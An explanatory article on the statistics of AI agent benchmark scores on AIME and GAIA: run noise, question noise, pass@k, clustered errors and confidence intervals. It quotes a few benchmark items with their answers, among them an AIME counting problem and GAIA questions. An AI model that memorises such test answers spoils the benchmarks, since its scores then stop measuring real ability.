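# How reliable are accuracy gains reported for AI agents on AIME and GAIA?

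## AIME, GAIA and how an agent's score is produced

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools and work in several steps. It can search the web, run code or open a file, then use the result to choose its next step. Researchers compare agents by their accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Papers on agents that reason and use tools often report results on AIME, which has 30 competition mathematics problems a year, and GAIA, which has research-style questions for general assistants, 165 of them with public answers. These papers often claim progress based on a gain of a few percentage points on either benchmark.

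An agent may answer the same question differently each time it is asked. AIME and GAIA are also small question sets, so chance alone can produce a gain of a few percentage points.

### AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour contest for high-school students, with 15 questions whose answers are all integers from 0 to 999. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites students who did very well in its earlier contests. It sets two versions a year, AIME I and AIME II, the second for students who cannot attend on the main date. The MAA disqualifies any student who sits both, but evaluators combine them into a 30-question test for language models.

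The format suits automatic marking because a program only has to compare two integers, and a blind guess has about one chance in a thousand of being right. The questions are also hard. According to *AIME Benchmark*, a results page from the evaluation company Vals AI, the median human entrant has historically answered four to six of the 15 correctly. In one of its sample problems, nine baseball players each choose chocolate, vanilla or strawberry ice cream. At least one player chooses each flavour, more choose chocolate than vanilla, and more choose vanilla than strawberry. The task is to count the possible assignments and give the remainder when that number is divided by 1000. The possible splits are 6-2-1, 5-3-1 and 4-3-2, which give 252 + 504 + 1260 = 2016 assignments, so the answer is 16. A DeepSeek model answered correctly, but Grok 2 counted a 7-1-1 split, which the conditions exclude,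 and got it wrong.

Evaluators usually report AIME scores separately for each year because the questions and answers are public. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), for example, has separate columns for AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. A model whose training data was collected after a contest may have seen the solutions, so the newest contests are the cleanest test. Vals AI thought it suspicious that models did significantly better on the 2024 questions than on the 2025 ones, though a harder 2025 contest could also explain the gap.

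### GAIA

Unlike most benchmark builders, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wanted the questions in *GAIA* to be ones that people find simple but tedious, and that a machine could answer only by carrying out a chain of steps correctly. Their human annotators scored 92%, against 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. By June 2026 the best entry on the official leaderboard had scored 93%. The 466 questions cover daily personal tasks, science and general knowledge. Some come with a file such as a spreadsheet, an image or a recording. Depending on the question, an agent has to browse the web, write code, read unusual file types or interpret pictures, sound and video. The answer is always short: a number, a few words, or a comma-separated list.

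One of the easier GAIA questions asks for the actual enrolment in a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients from January to May 2018, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The answer is 90. The annotator who wrote the question took eight minutes and eight steps to answer it with a web browser, including finding the site, searching it, narrowing the results to clinical trials, opening the right one, checking the dates and switching to the tabular view.

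Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels by how many steps and tools the annotators used to answer them. The definitions are loose. For example, the acne question is in Level 1 even though it took eight steps and the limit for that level is five.

| Level | Rough definition | All questions | Public questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tool, or one tool and at most 5 steps | 146 | 53 |
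| 2 | About 5 to 10 steps, several tools combined | 245 | 86 |
| 3 | Any number of steps and tools | 75 | 26 |
| Total | | 466 | 165 |

The remaining questions form a test set whose answers the GAIA team keeps private so nobody can train on them or look them up. The original paper has 166 questions with public answers and 300 with private ones; *SCOPE* (2025) reports the split now in use as 165 and 301. Researchers who want to score their own agents have to use the public part, known as the validation set.

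Marking is less reliable on GAIA than on AIME because many answers depend on web pages that have changed since 2023. In *GAIA-Verified* (July 2026), anivenu, a user of the data-sharing platform Hugging Face, audited the 165 public questions and judged 27 defective, some because the source had changed and others because the reference answer had been wrong from the start. An agent can answer such a question correctly and still be marked wrong.

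### From prompt to mark

The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that manages the tools, memory, retries and final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) treats the scaffold as a function that takes a question and returns a response. The choice of scaffold can change a model's score substantially. On *GAIA Benchmark*, the same project's results page, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high reasoning effort scored 64.2% on the public questions in one scaffold and 35.8% in another.

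*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an abridged trace of one GAIA question. The question asks for the 2020 population, to the nearest thousand, of the island that the longest-lived vertebrate is named after, according to Wikipedia as of 1 January 2021. In the paper's scaffold, one model, the orchestrator, gives subtasks to a second model, the sub-agent, which does the searching.

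The attempt begins with a prompt containing the question, instructions and a list of available tools. The model then writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. When the model calls a tool, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

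In this trace, the sub-agent's first search identified the Greenland shark. Its second, for Greenland's population, returned 56,699, but that figure was for 2024, the wrong year. The sub-agent searched more than twenty more times, then opened the current Wikipedia page, which had figures for 2022 and 2025. At its 27th step, it asked the orchestrator for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a code tool and an example of how to query Wikipedia's revision history. It found 56,081 with one script, and the agent submitted "56,000".

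All three of the too-recent figures round to 57,000. A single different choice in a long series could have led the sub-agent to settle for one of them, and the agent would then have failed the question.

The last stage is extracting and marking the answer. GAIA's standard prompt requires the model to end with "FINAL ANSWER" and a bare answer, without units or commas in numbers. AIME prompts commonly require the answer in a LaTeX box, from which a program extracts it. GAIA's official scorer tidies the format somewhat and checks for a near-exact match with the reference answer. Feng and colleagues use a similar match and, where it fails, have a language model judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. The comma in "56,000" breaks GAIA's formatting rule, but the tidying presumably removed it, and the attempt counted as a success.

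Chance can affect the score at several points. The model samples its tokens at random, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that larger models can give varying output even at temperature zero. Search engines and live pages return different content on different days. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that scaffolds can fail silently, so that a crash looks like a wrong answer. A language model used as a grader can also mark the same answer differently on different runs.

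Mialon and colleagues called GAIA robust to the randomness of token generation because only the final answer counts. Differences in wording don't affect the score, since two differently phrased responses that reach 56,000 earn the same mark, but the score can still change if a run ends at 57,000 instead. Their own results varied between runs. GPT-4 averaged 9.1% on Level 1 over three runs, with a margin of plus or minus 2.5 points. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats correctness on a GAIA question as inherently random from run to run, which seems more accurate.

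### Run, pass@1, pass@k and maj@k

In a run, an agent attempts every question in the set once. Suppose an agent makes four runs over three AIME-style questions. The answers here are invented, and a tick marks each correct one.

| Question (correct answer) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Correct | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (16) | 16 ✓ | 16 ✓ | 88 | 16 ✓ | 3 of 4 | 16 ✓ |
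| B (204) | 204 ✓ | 110 | 37 | 204 ✓ | 2 of 4 | 204 ✓ |
| C (73) | 81 | 81 | 73 ✓ | 81 | 1 of 4 | 81 |
| Score of the run | 67% | 33% | 33% | 67% | | |

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the questions. The estimate from this table is (3/4 + 2/4 + 1/4) / 3 = 50%. A researcher who stopped after one run would have reported either 33% or 67%. Some papers write "avg@4" for a pass@1 estimated from four runs.

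Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over the questions. Each question here has at least one tick, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. When k is smaller than the number of attempts, n, the standard estimate for a question with c correct attempts is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. For k = 2 the formula gives 1 for question A, 1 − 1/6 = 5/6 for B and 1 − 3/6 = 1/2 for C, so pass@2 is 78%.

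Majority-vote accuracy, or maj@k, is the probability that the most frequent answer among k attempts is correct, averaged over the questions. When all four attempts vote, the most frequent answer is right on A and B but wrong on C, so maj@4 is 67%. The correct answer to B wins with only two votes because the two wrong answers differ. On C, voting does worse than a single attempt, which had some chance of being correct, because the agent gives the wrong answer 81 often enough for it to win the vote.

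So the same twelve attempts yield 50%, 67% or 100%. Gaps this wide also occur in practice. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, averaged 43.8% over eight attempts per question on AIME 2024, while the same attempts gave a pass@8 of 76.7%. A user could reach the second figure only with some way of recognising the correct answer among the eight. Majority voting doesn't require this, so it is also used as a method for answering questions. In *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), for example, Llama and Qwen models answer AIME questions by majority vote.

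### What one question is worth

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to the score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) warns that this alone makes comparisons on AIME 2024 unreliable. On GAIA's 165 public questions, each correct answer adds 0.6 points. When the levels are scored separately, it adds 1.9 points on Level 1, 1.2 on Level 2, and 3.8 on Level 3, which has 26 questions, fewer than AIME. Averaging eight runs of AIME reduces the smallest possible change to 0.4 points, but the score still comes from only 30 questions.

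The gap between two agents' GAIA scores can amount to only a few questions. The top two entries on *GAIA Benchmark* stand at 64.85% and 64.24%, or 107 and 106 correct answers. Feng and colleagues report 78.2% for their agent with Gemini-3-Flash and 76.4% for the best competing agent, or 129 and 126 correct answers. Based on the level scores, the net difference is two questions on Level 2 and one on Level 3.

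A typical claimed gain of 3 points amounts to five questions on GAIA and slightly less than one on AIME. A single run of each agent on AIME therefore could not produce a gain of exactly 3 points.

The older agent used as the baseline for a reported gain may differ from the new one in its model, scaffold, scorer or all three. EvalScope, an open-source evaluation toolkit, runs GAIA with a single command-line tool and the official rule-based scorer, while Feng and colleagues give their agent five tools, including image and audio analysis, and use a more lenient scorer. A score from one set-up is therefore a poor baseline for the other. It is also unfair to compare a majority vote over many attempts with a competitor's single attempt.

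Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different sets of questions. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) uses an "AIME 2024" set of 45 questions, described as that year's two exams combined, although two exams have only 30 questions, and an "AIME 2025" set of 15. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* uses 27 questions from GAIA's Level 1. Sometimes the set shrinks without comment. One baseline in the tables of Feng and colleagues scores 76.9% on Level 1, which is impossible with 53 questions but matches 40 correct answers out of 52, so one question may have been left out.

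The number of runs behind a score also varies. Vals AI ran each model eight times on each AIME year and averaged the results. Each agent on *GAIA Benchmark* was run once, at a cost of between $5 and nearly $1,700. The GAIA team lists only the best run for each of its own entries on the official leaderboard, and that run will tend to score above the agent's average. Feng and colleagues, in their comparison of training methods, evaluated the two best performers in each task category twice and everything else once.

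## What a reported accuracy is an estimate of

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open model, scored an average of 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs. That figure can be used to estimate how often the model solves these 30 problems or how often it would solve problems like them, but the uncertainty is several times larger for the second estimate.

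### Two targets

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without making clear which they mean. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

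What a reported accuracy should estimate depends on the claim it supports. Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that accuracy on the fixed questions is enough when answering those questions is the goal, as in a driving theory test with a published question list or an attempt on particular open problems. For most benchmarks, he argues, people care about the ability behind the score. A paper that says its agent "reasons better" because it gained three points on AIME is making a claim about questions outside the set.

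In an example from Wang, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and each would repeat its answers if asked again. B is certainly better on these 100 questions. But if each model has an even chance of being right on a newly drawn question, its number correct out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two is very weak evidence that B would do better on another 100.

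A reported accuracy is subject to two kinds of variation. Run noise is the variation in a score when the same agent repeats the same questions. Question noise is the variation that comes from which questions are in the set. Repeating the evaluation reveals only run noise, because the questions stay the same.

### The variance of a mean score

Suppose the agent has a fixed probability pᵢ of answering question i correctly on any one attempt. The attempt scores 1 or 0, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is largest for a question the agent gets right half the time and zero for one it always or never solves. Averaging T attempts at the question divides the variance by T. Averaging over n questions, with independent luck on each, gives

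variance on these exact questions = σ_w² / (nT)

where σ_w², the within-question variance, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the set.

For the first target that is the whole variance, because the pᵢ are fixed. For the second, the pᵢ are also a matter of luck, since a different set of n questions would have had a different average difficulty. If σ_b², the between-question variance, is the variance of pᵢ across the population of questions, then the average of n of them has variance σ_b²/n. The luck of the draw and the luck of the attempts are uncorrelated, so the variances add:

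variance for questions like these = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

The number of runs, T, appears only in the second term, so more runs push run noise towards zero but don't change question noise. More questions reduce both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this split from the law of total variance. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses a similar two-stage model, in which each question's difficulty is drawn first and the AI model's answers second.

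When answers are simply right or wrong, the two parts have a fixed sum. Write μ for the expected accuracy. Then σ_b² is the average of pᵢ² minus μ², and σ_w² is μ minus the average of pᵢ², so

σ_b² + σ_w² = μ(1 − μ)

Two agents could both average 50% on AIME's 30 questions, one by solving the same 15 every time and the other by having an even chance on each. The first agent's score would be the same on every run, while the second's would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. But as an estimate of accuracy on new questions, a single-run score from either agent has a standard error of 9.1 points. The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would have over hypothetical repetitions of the evaluation. Readers can therefore calculate a single run's standard error for new questions from just the published accuracy μ and the number of questions n, as √(μ(1 − μ)/n).

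The intraclass correlation (ICC) describes how the total divides:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in single-attempt outcomes that comes from differences between questions. An agent that always solves the same 15 problems and fails the rest has an ICC of 1, and an agent whose success on every problem is a coin flip has an ICC of 0.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC) alongside accuracy as a measure of an agent's consistency. On GAIA's Level 3, they found an ICC of 0.304 for GPT-4o with search, at 6.6% accuracy, and 0.629 for GPT-5 with search, at 44.2%. They interpret the rise as a large improvement in consistency. This seems doubtful, because the ICC also depends on how widely the questions differ in difficulty for the agent, and they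 can't differ much for an agent that fails nearly all of them. Their figures imply a within-question variance of about 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.092 for GPT-5. On Level 3's 26 questions, that gives a standard deviation between runs of 4.1 points for GPT-4o and 5.9 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's score varies more despite its higher ICC.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run noise. The example is a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. This eliminates the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, but more runs can no longer reduce any of it.

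### AIME 2024 with real numbers

The ten runs behind the 28.7% had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. That is the run noise of a single run. The total for new questions comes from the accuracy:

- 0.287 × 0.713 / 30 = 0.00682, a standard error of 8.3 points.
- The run noise accounts for 0.048² = 0.00230 of that variance.
- The remaining 0.00452 is question noise, with a standard error of 6.7 points.

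The ICC is 0.00452 / 0.00682, or 0.66. The table shows how the standard error, in percentage points, changes with more runs. The last column shows the results of a common but mistaken calculation, explained below.

| Runs | For these 30 questions | For questions like them | Treating all attempts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
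| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.0 |

With ten runs, the 95% margin of error for the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 is about 3 points. For AIME-style problems in general, the margin is about 13.5 points, a range of 15% to 42%. Increasing the number of runs from ten to 64 barely changes this wider margin.

The estimates of 4.8 points for run noise and 6.7 for question noise are rough. A standard deviation computed from ten scores is typically off by about a quarter, so the true run noise could easily be 3.6 or 6.0 points, which would put the question noise at 7.4 or 5.7. Wang warns that the spread of run scores gives an inaccurate estimate of run noise, and that question-level results give a much better one. An evaluator who has kept the question-level results can estimate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for each question and average these estimates.

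The same model averaged 22.3% over ten runs on AIME 2025, 6.4 points lower than on AIME 2024. The standard error of that difference is 2.2 points from run noise alone, so the model almost certainly does worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones. Including question noise raises the standard error to about 9 points, so a gap of this size between two sets of 30 problems is unremarkable.

Standard errors are smaller on GAIA because it has 165 public questions, but they are still considerable. An agent with 70% accuracy and an ICC of 0.7 would have a single-run standard error of 3.6 points for new questions. Question noise alone would give 3.0 points, and run noise alone 2.0. These errors are for one agent's score. When two agents answer the same questions, some of the question noise cancels in the difference between their scores.

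### Repeated attempts are not new questions

The last column of the table comes from dividing μ(1 − μ) by nT, the total number of attempts, which treats the attempts as independent. Ten runs of AIME produce 300 marks, which are not independent because they come from ten attempts at each of 30 questions. If the model cannot solve a problem, all ten attempts at it fail.

Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in their first formula for the standard error, √(μ(1 − μ)/(nT)), which they say shows that five or more runs substantially stabilise an estimate. Later in the paper they give the correct variance, σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT), and note that pooling individual attempts would violate independence. The first formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the ten-run AIME score. That is too large if the score estimates accuracy on the 30 questions themselves, where the standard error is 1.5 points,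 and far too small if it estimates accuracy on new questions, where it is 6.9.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) also count all four answers to each problem in the accuracy intervals for *MathArena*, which tests models on newly released mathematics contests. They report 91.25% plus or minus 2.4 points for GPT-5 on 130 problems from four contests, the margin expected from 520 independent answers. For new problems, the margin could be up to twice as wide, depending on the ICC. It would be 4.2 points at an ICC of 0.66. In a separate check, they sampled 100 solutions per problem from several models, formed 25 four-attempt scores for each model, and found that the scores clustered tightly. They took this as support for averaging four runs. The check is good evidence about run noise, but it doesn't show how much scores would vary on new problems, because all 25 scores came from the same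 ones.

Miller's general remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for observations that come in related groups. For scores s with overall mean s̄, it starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/N²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs i ≠ j in the same group

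where N is the total number of scores. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the added term is close to zero. Miller's main use for this is questions that belong together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was 1.62 against 0.86.

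With repeated runs, each question is a group and its T attempts are the members. The clustered formula then reduces to the standard deviation of the n per-question averages, divided by √n. This result already includes both kinds of noise, so no separate estimate of the ICC is needed.

Pooling understates the variance for new questions by a factor of 1 + (T − 1) × ICC, a standard formula in survey sampling called the design effect. For T = 10 runs and an ICC of 0.66, the factor is about 7, so 300 attempts at 30 problems give about as much precision as one attempt at each of 43 different problems. With unlimited runs, that number would rise only to n/ICC, or about 45 for n = 30 problems.

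In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked the same formula on real evaluation results. His main test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small Qwen model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. With 100 problems from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Additional variants of a template added little information beyond the first, and the same is true of repeated attempts at an AIME problem.

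Some papers do correctly treat the number of questions as the sample size. *KACE* (2026), which studies how to supply models with useful context for mathematics, compares methods on AIME 2025 by resampling whole problems. Its method scored 1.1 to 7.8 points higher than the other methods. The paper claims only the ordering of the methods, not statistical significance, because 30 problems "cannot resolve differences of a few problems".

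### When the set is small

The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the reported accuracy to 1.96 above it. Miller recommends this interval because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. But Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that many current benchmarks are too small for this approximation. Their examples include AIME, which they count as 15 questions.

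They tested it by simulation, drawing 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generating 200 sets of results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counting how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also did poorly on small sets. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval performed well.

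For an observed accuracy p̂ on n questions, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

The usual interval uses the standard error at the observed accuracy. Wilson's interval instead includes each true accuracy that would make the observed one unsurprising, judged by the standard error at that true accuracy. This pulls the interval's centre towards 50%. The Bayesian version starts from a uniform prior, under which every accuracy is equally plausible. After S correct answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is its middle 95%.

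An agent that gets 28 of 30 AIME problems right in one run scores 93.3%. The table shows this result and a perfect score, and adds the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method that Bowyer and colleagues consider too conservative.

| Method | 28 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 84.4% to 102.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 78.7% to 98.2% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 78.6% to 98.0% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
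| Clopper–Pearson | 77.9% to 99.2% | 88.4% to 100% |

The normal approximation allows an accuracy above 100% in the first case and implies complete certainty in the second. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real AIME 2025 results. For 28 of 30 correct, the approximation's lower limit is also almost six points higher than Wilson's.

This objection matters most for AIME scores near the top of the scale, where strong models now are. For 9 of 30 correct, the normal interval is 13.6% to 46.4% and Wilson's is 16.7% to 47.9%, and both lead to the same conclusion. For 129 of 165 correct on GAIA, the result that Feng and colleagues reported, the normal interval is 71.9% to 84.5% and Wilson's is 71.3% to 83.8%. The simulation also somewhat overstates how well the Bayesian interval performs, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its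 prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and found that the Bayesian interval's coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal approximation.

Miller's theory assumes a large number of questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000, so *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* conflicts with him less than its title might suggest. Wilson's formula takes no extra effort, so there seems little reason not to use it for a single run of AIME.

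A Wilson interval does not fix the pooling mistake, because entering 280 correct out of 300 attempts still gives an interval that is much too narrow for new questions. Bowyer and colleagues have a Bayesian model for grouped questions, in which each group has its own success rate. An evaluator could apply it to repeated runs by treating each question as a group. In their tests on grouped data, clustered standard errors with the normal approximation also gave intervals that were too narrow when the set was small. NIST favours a related method, generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In NIST's data on 22 AI models, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

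### Are AIME questions a sample of anything?

All of the question noise above depends on the assumption that the benchmark's questions are a random draw from a larger population, which Miller describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". A committee wrote and chose the AIME problems, presumably balancing topics and difficulty, so they are not a random draw.

That balance affects the size of the error, because if every contest runs from easy problems to very hard ones, its average difficulty varies less than that of 30 problems drawn at random. Qiu found this effect on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, but 99% of the time when the mix was fixed, so in that case it was wider than necessary. The 6.7 points for AIME 2024 are probably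 too high for the same reason, though no source gives a figure for the excess.

A more serious objection is that a model may do better on old problems than on new ones because it has seen the old ones. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, using human results to adjust for each year's difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 problems than the adjustment predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40 points better. The team also found eight AIME 2025 problems online in similar form, although these were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. *A Sober Look* reports that LIMR, a method that trains a Qwen mathematics model by reinforcement learning, raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 20.7% to 30.7%, while its AIME 2025 score went from 8.7% to 7.8%. If a model or a training method has adapted to the 2024 problems, its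 score on them is a biased estimate of its score on new ones, and the standard error does not account for that bias.

Contests like AIME do, however, produce new problems every year in the same format, for the same kind of entrant. Balunovic and colleagues argue that people already trust small contests to rank human competitors. They found rank correlations above 80% between models' results on AIME and those on two university-run contests, HMMT and CMIMC. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's scores are almost always very consistent between editions from before and after its release. That finding gives some support to treating editions as interchangeable samples, but it concerns a platform that has retired its contest benchmarks and now builds new sets from research papers.

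A high rank correlation shows that strong models beat weak ones on every contest, but it is much weaker evidence about small gaps between models. GLM 4.5 beat Grok 4 by 93.3% to 90.8% on AIME 2025, but Grok 4 led by 92.5% to 77.5% on HMMT, which has similar problems.

The sampling assumption is literally false, but rejecting it doesn't justify using the smaller error bar for a general claim. Unless the 30 problems represent some population, a score on them is no evidence about other problems, and a paper can claim only that its agent did better on that year's AIME. Any broader claim relies on the assumption, so its error bar has to include question noise.

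GAIA has an advantage because the larger set of questions actually exists. Its 165 public and 301 private questions come from the same project, and the public part holds 35% or 36% of the original questions at each of the three levels. If the split was otherwise random, the public questions are a sample from a real population of 466. For an estimate of accuracy on all 466, the question variance falls to 1 − 165/466, or 65%, of its former size, because 165 of the questions have already been seen. In the earlier example, with 70% accuracy and an ICC of 0.7, question noise would fall from 3.0 points to 2.4. A team can also check its public score directly by submitting its agent's answers to the leaderboard and comparing the private score with the public one.

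## How much scores move when nothing is changed

Question noise, the variation in scores due to the choice of questions, has to be estimated with a formula because there is no second AIME 2024 to test on. Run noise can be measured directly by running the same agent on the same questions many times, as several groups have now done. The standard deviation between runs is typically about 5 points for small reasoning models on AIME 2024, and about 2 points for two search agents on GAIA's 165 public questions.

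### Twenty runs of AIME 2024

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* tests nine small open models on AIME 2024, six with about 1.5 billion parameters and three with about 7 billion. Each model takes the test twenty times on the same machine, with the same software, prompt and temperature. Only the seed changes between runs. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so a new seed means new random draws whenever the model picks a token.

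The paper's text, including in its current version, gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper part of that range is impossible for independent attempts at 30 questions, because the standard deviation can be at most 9.1 points, which occurs when a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly. The paper's main results table has smaller figures. Of its 33 models, each run ten times on AIME 2024, 26 have standard deviations between 3 and 9 points. The other seven are below 3 points, and all of them solve less than 20% of the problems. Among the 20 models that solve more than 20%, the median is 4.8 points.

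The "5 to 15" may really be the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Over 20 runs, that gap averages 3.7 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 4 points would produce a gap of about 15 points.

Even the lower figure is large compared with the gains papers report. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points, two runs of the same model differ by 5.4 points on average, so the difference between them would often look like a publishable improvement.

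The paper recommends at least ten runs for a benchmark as small as AIME. It plots how much an average score varies when the average combines one to ten runs. The variation is extreme for one run, still large for two, and much smaller by ten. Run noise falls smoothly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so ten is a sensible convention rather than the threshold the caption describes. The number of runs behind published scores varies widely. In the paper's survey of open models, the AIME 2024 scores for LIMO and Oat-Zero came from a single run, several others from four or five, and DeepSeek's from 64.

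### Settings, machines and software

Two groups that test the same model rarely use exactly the same set-up. *A Sober Look* also measures how much these differences affect scores by varying one part of the set-up at a time. It varies temperature and top-p, a setting that restricts each draw to the most likely tokens. It also compares five computing clusters with different processors, and two evaluation frameworks, the software packages that send prompts and mark answers.

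Some of these differences would have appeared anyway, because each score still contains random variation between runs. The last column below gives the estimated average gap between the highest and lowest scores if the varied factor had no effect. The estimates use typical standard deviations from the paper's main table and assume ten runs per score, the paper's default, or three for the frameworks.

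| What varied | Largest difference reported | Expected from run noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (11 values) | 15 points | about 5 |
| Top-p (11 values) | 8 points | about 5 |
| Computing cluster (5) | 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B, 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | about 4.5 |
| Framework (2) | 4.5 points for S1.1-7B, 0 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | about 2 |

Temperature clearly affects accuracy, which tends to peak at higher temperatures, although scores are also less stable there. The models in the paper's survey had published scores at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so a new method can seem to beat an old one simply because it was tested at a better temperature. The paper advises tuning the temperature separately for each model. That is fair to both sides of a comparison, but it can inflate the scores if the tuning uses the same 30 problems as the final test. Even if all 11 temperatures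 were equally good and each score averaged ten runs, the best score would be about 2.4 points above the true accuracy.

The other effects are less certain. The 8-point effect of top-p is the largest difference across nine models and three benchmarks, and the largest of so many differences will usually be well above the average. Between clusters, a 6-point difference could easily arise by chance, and an 8-point one is borderline. These numbers seem too weak to support the paper's conclusion that hardware measurably changes accuracy even after averaging over seeds.

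The framework comparison is weaker still. The text describes the differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but in the table S1.1-7B scores 22.2% in one framework and 17.7% in the other. With three runs of 30 questions each, that is 20 correct answers out of 90 versus 16. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so chance could easily explain the gap.

### Rounding at temperature zero

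Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that the same prompt often gives different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). They trace the differences to rounding.

Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Many models run in a 16-bit format, BF16, which can store 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. One of the paper's examples is the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

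A language model performs a huge number of these additions for every token. The processors (GPUs) split the work, and the order of the additions depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs, and the batch size (how many prompts they process together). The resulting differences in token probabilities are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration. Under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After a different word, the rest of the output can differ too.

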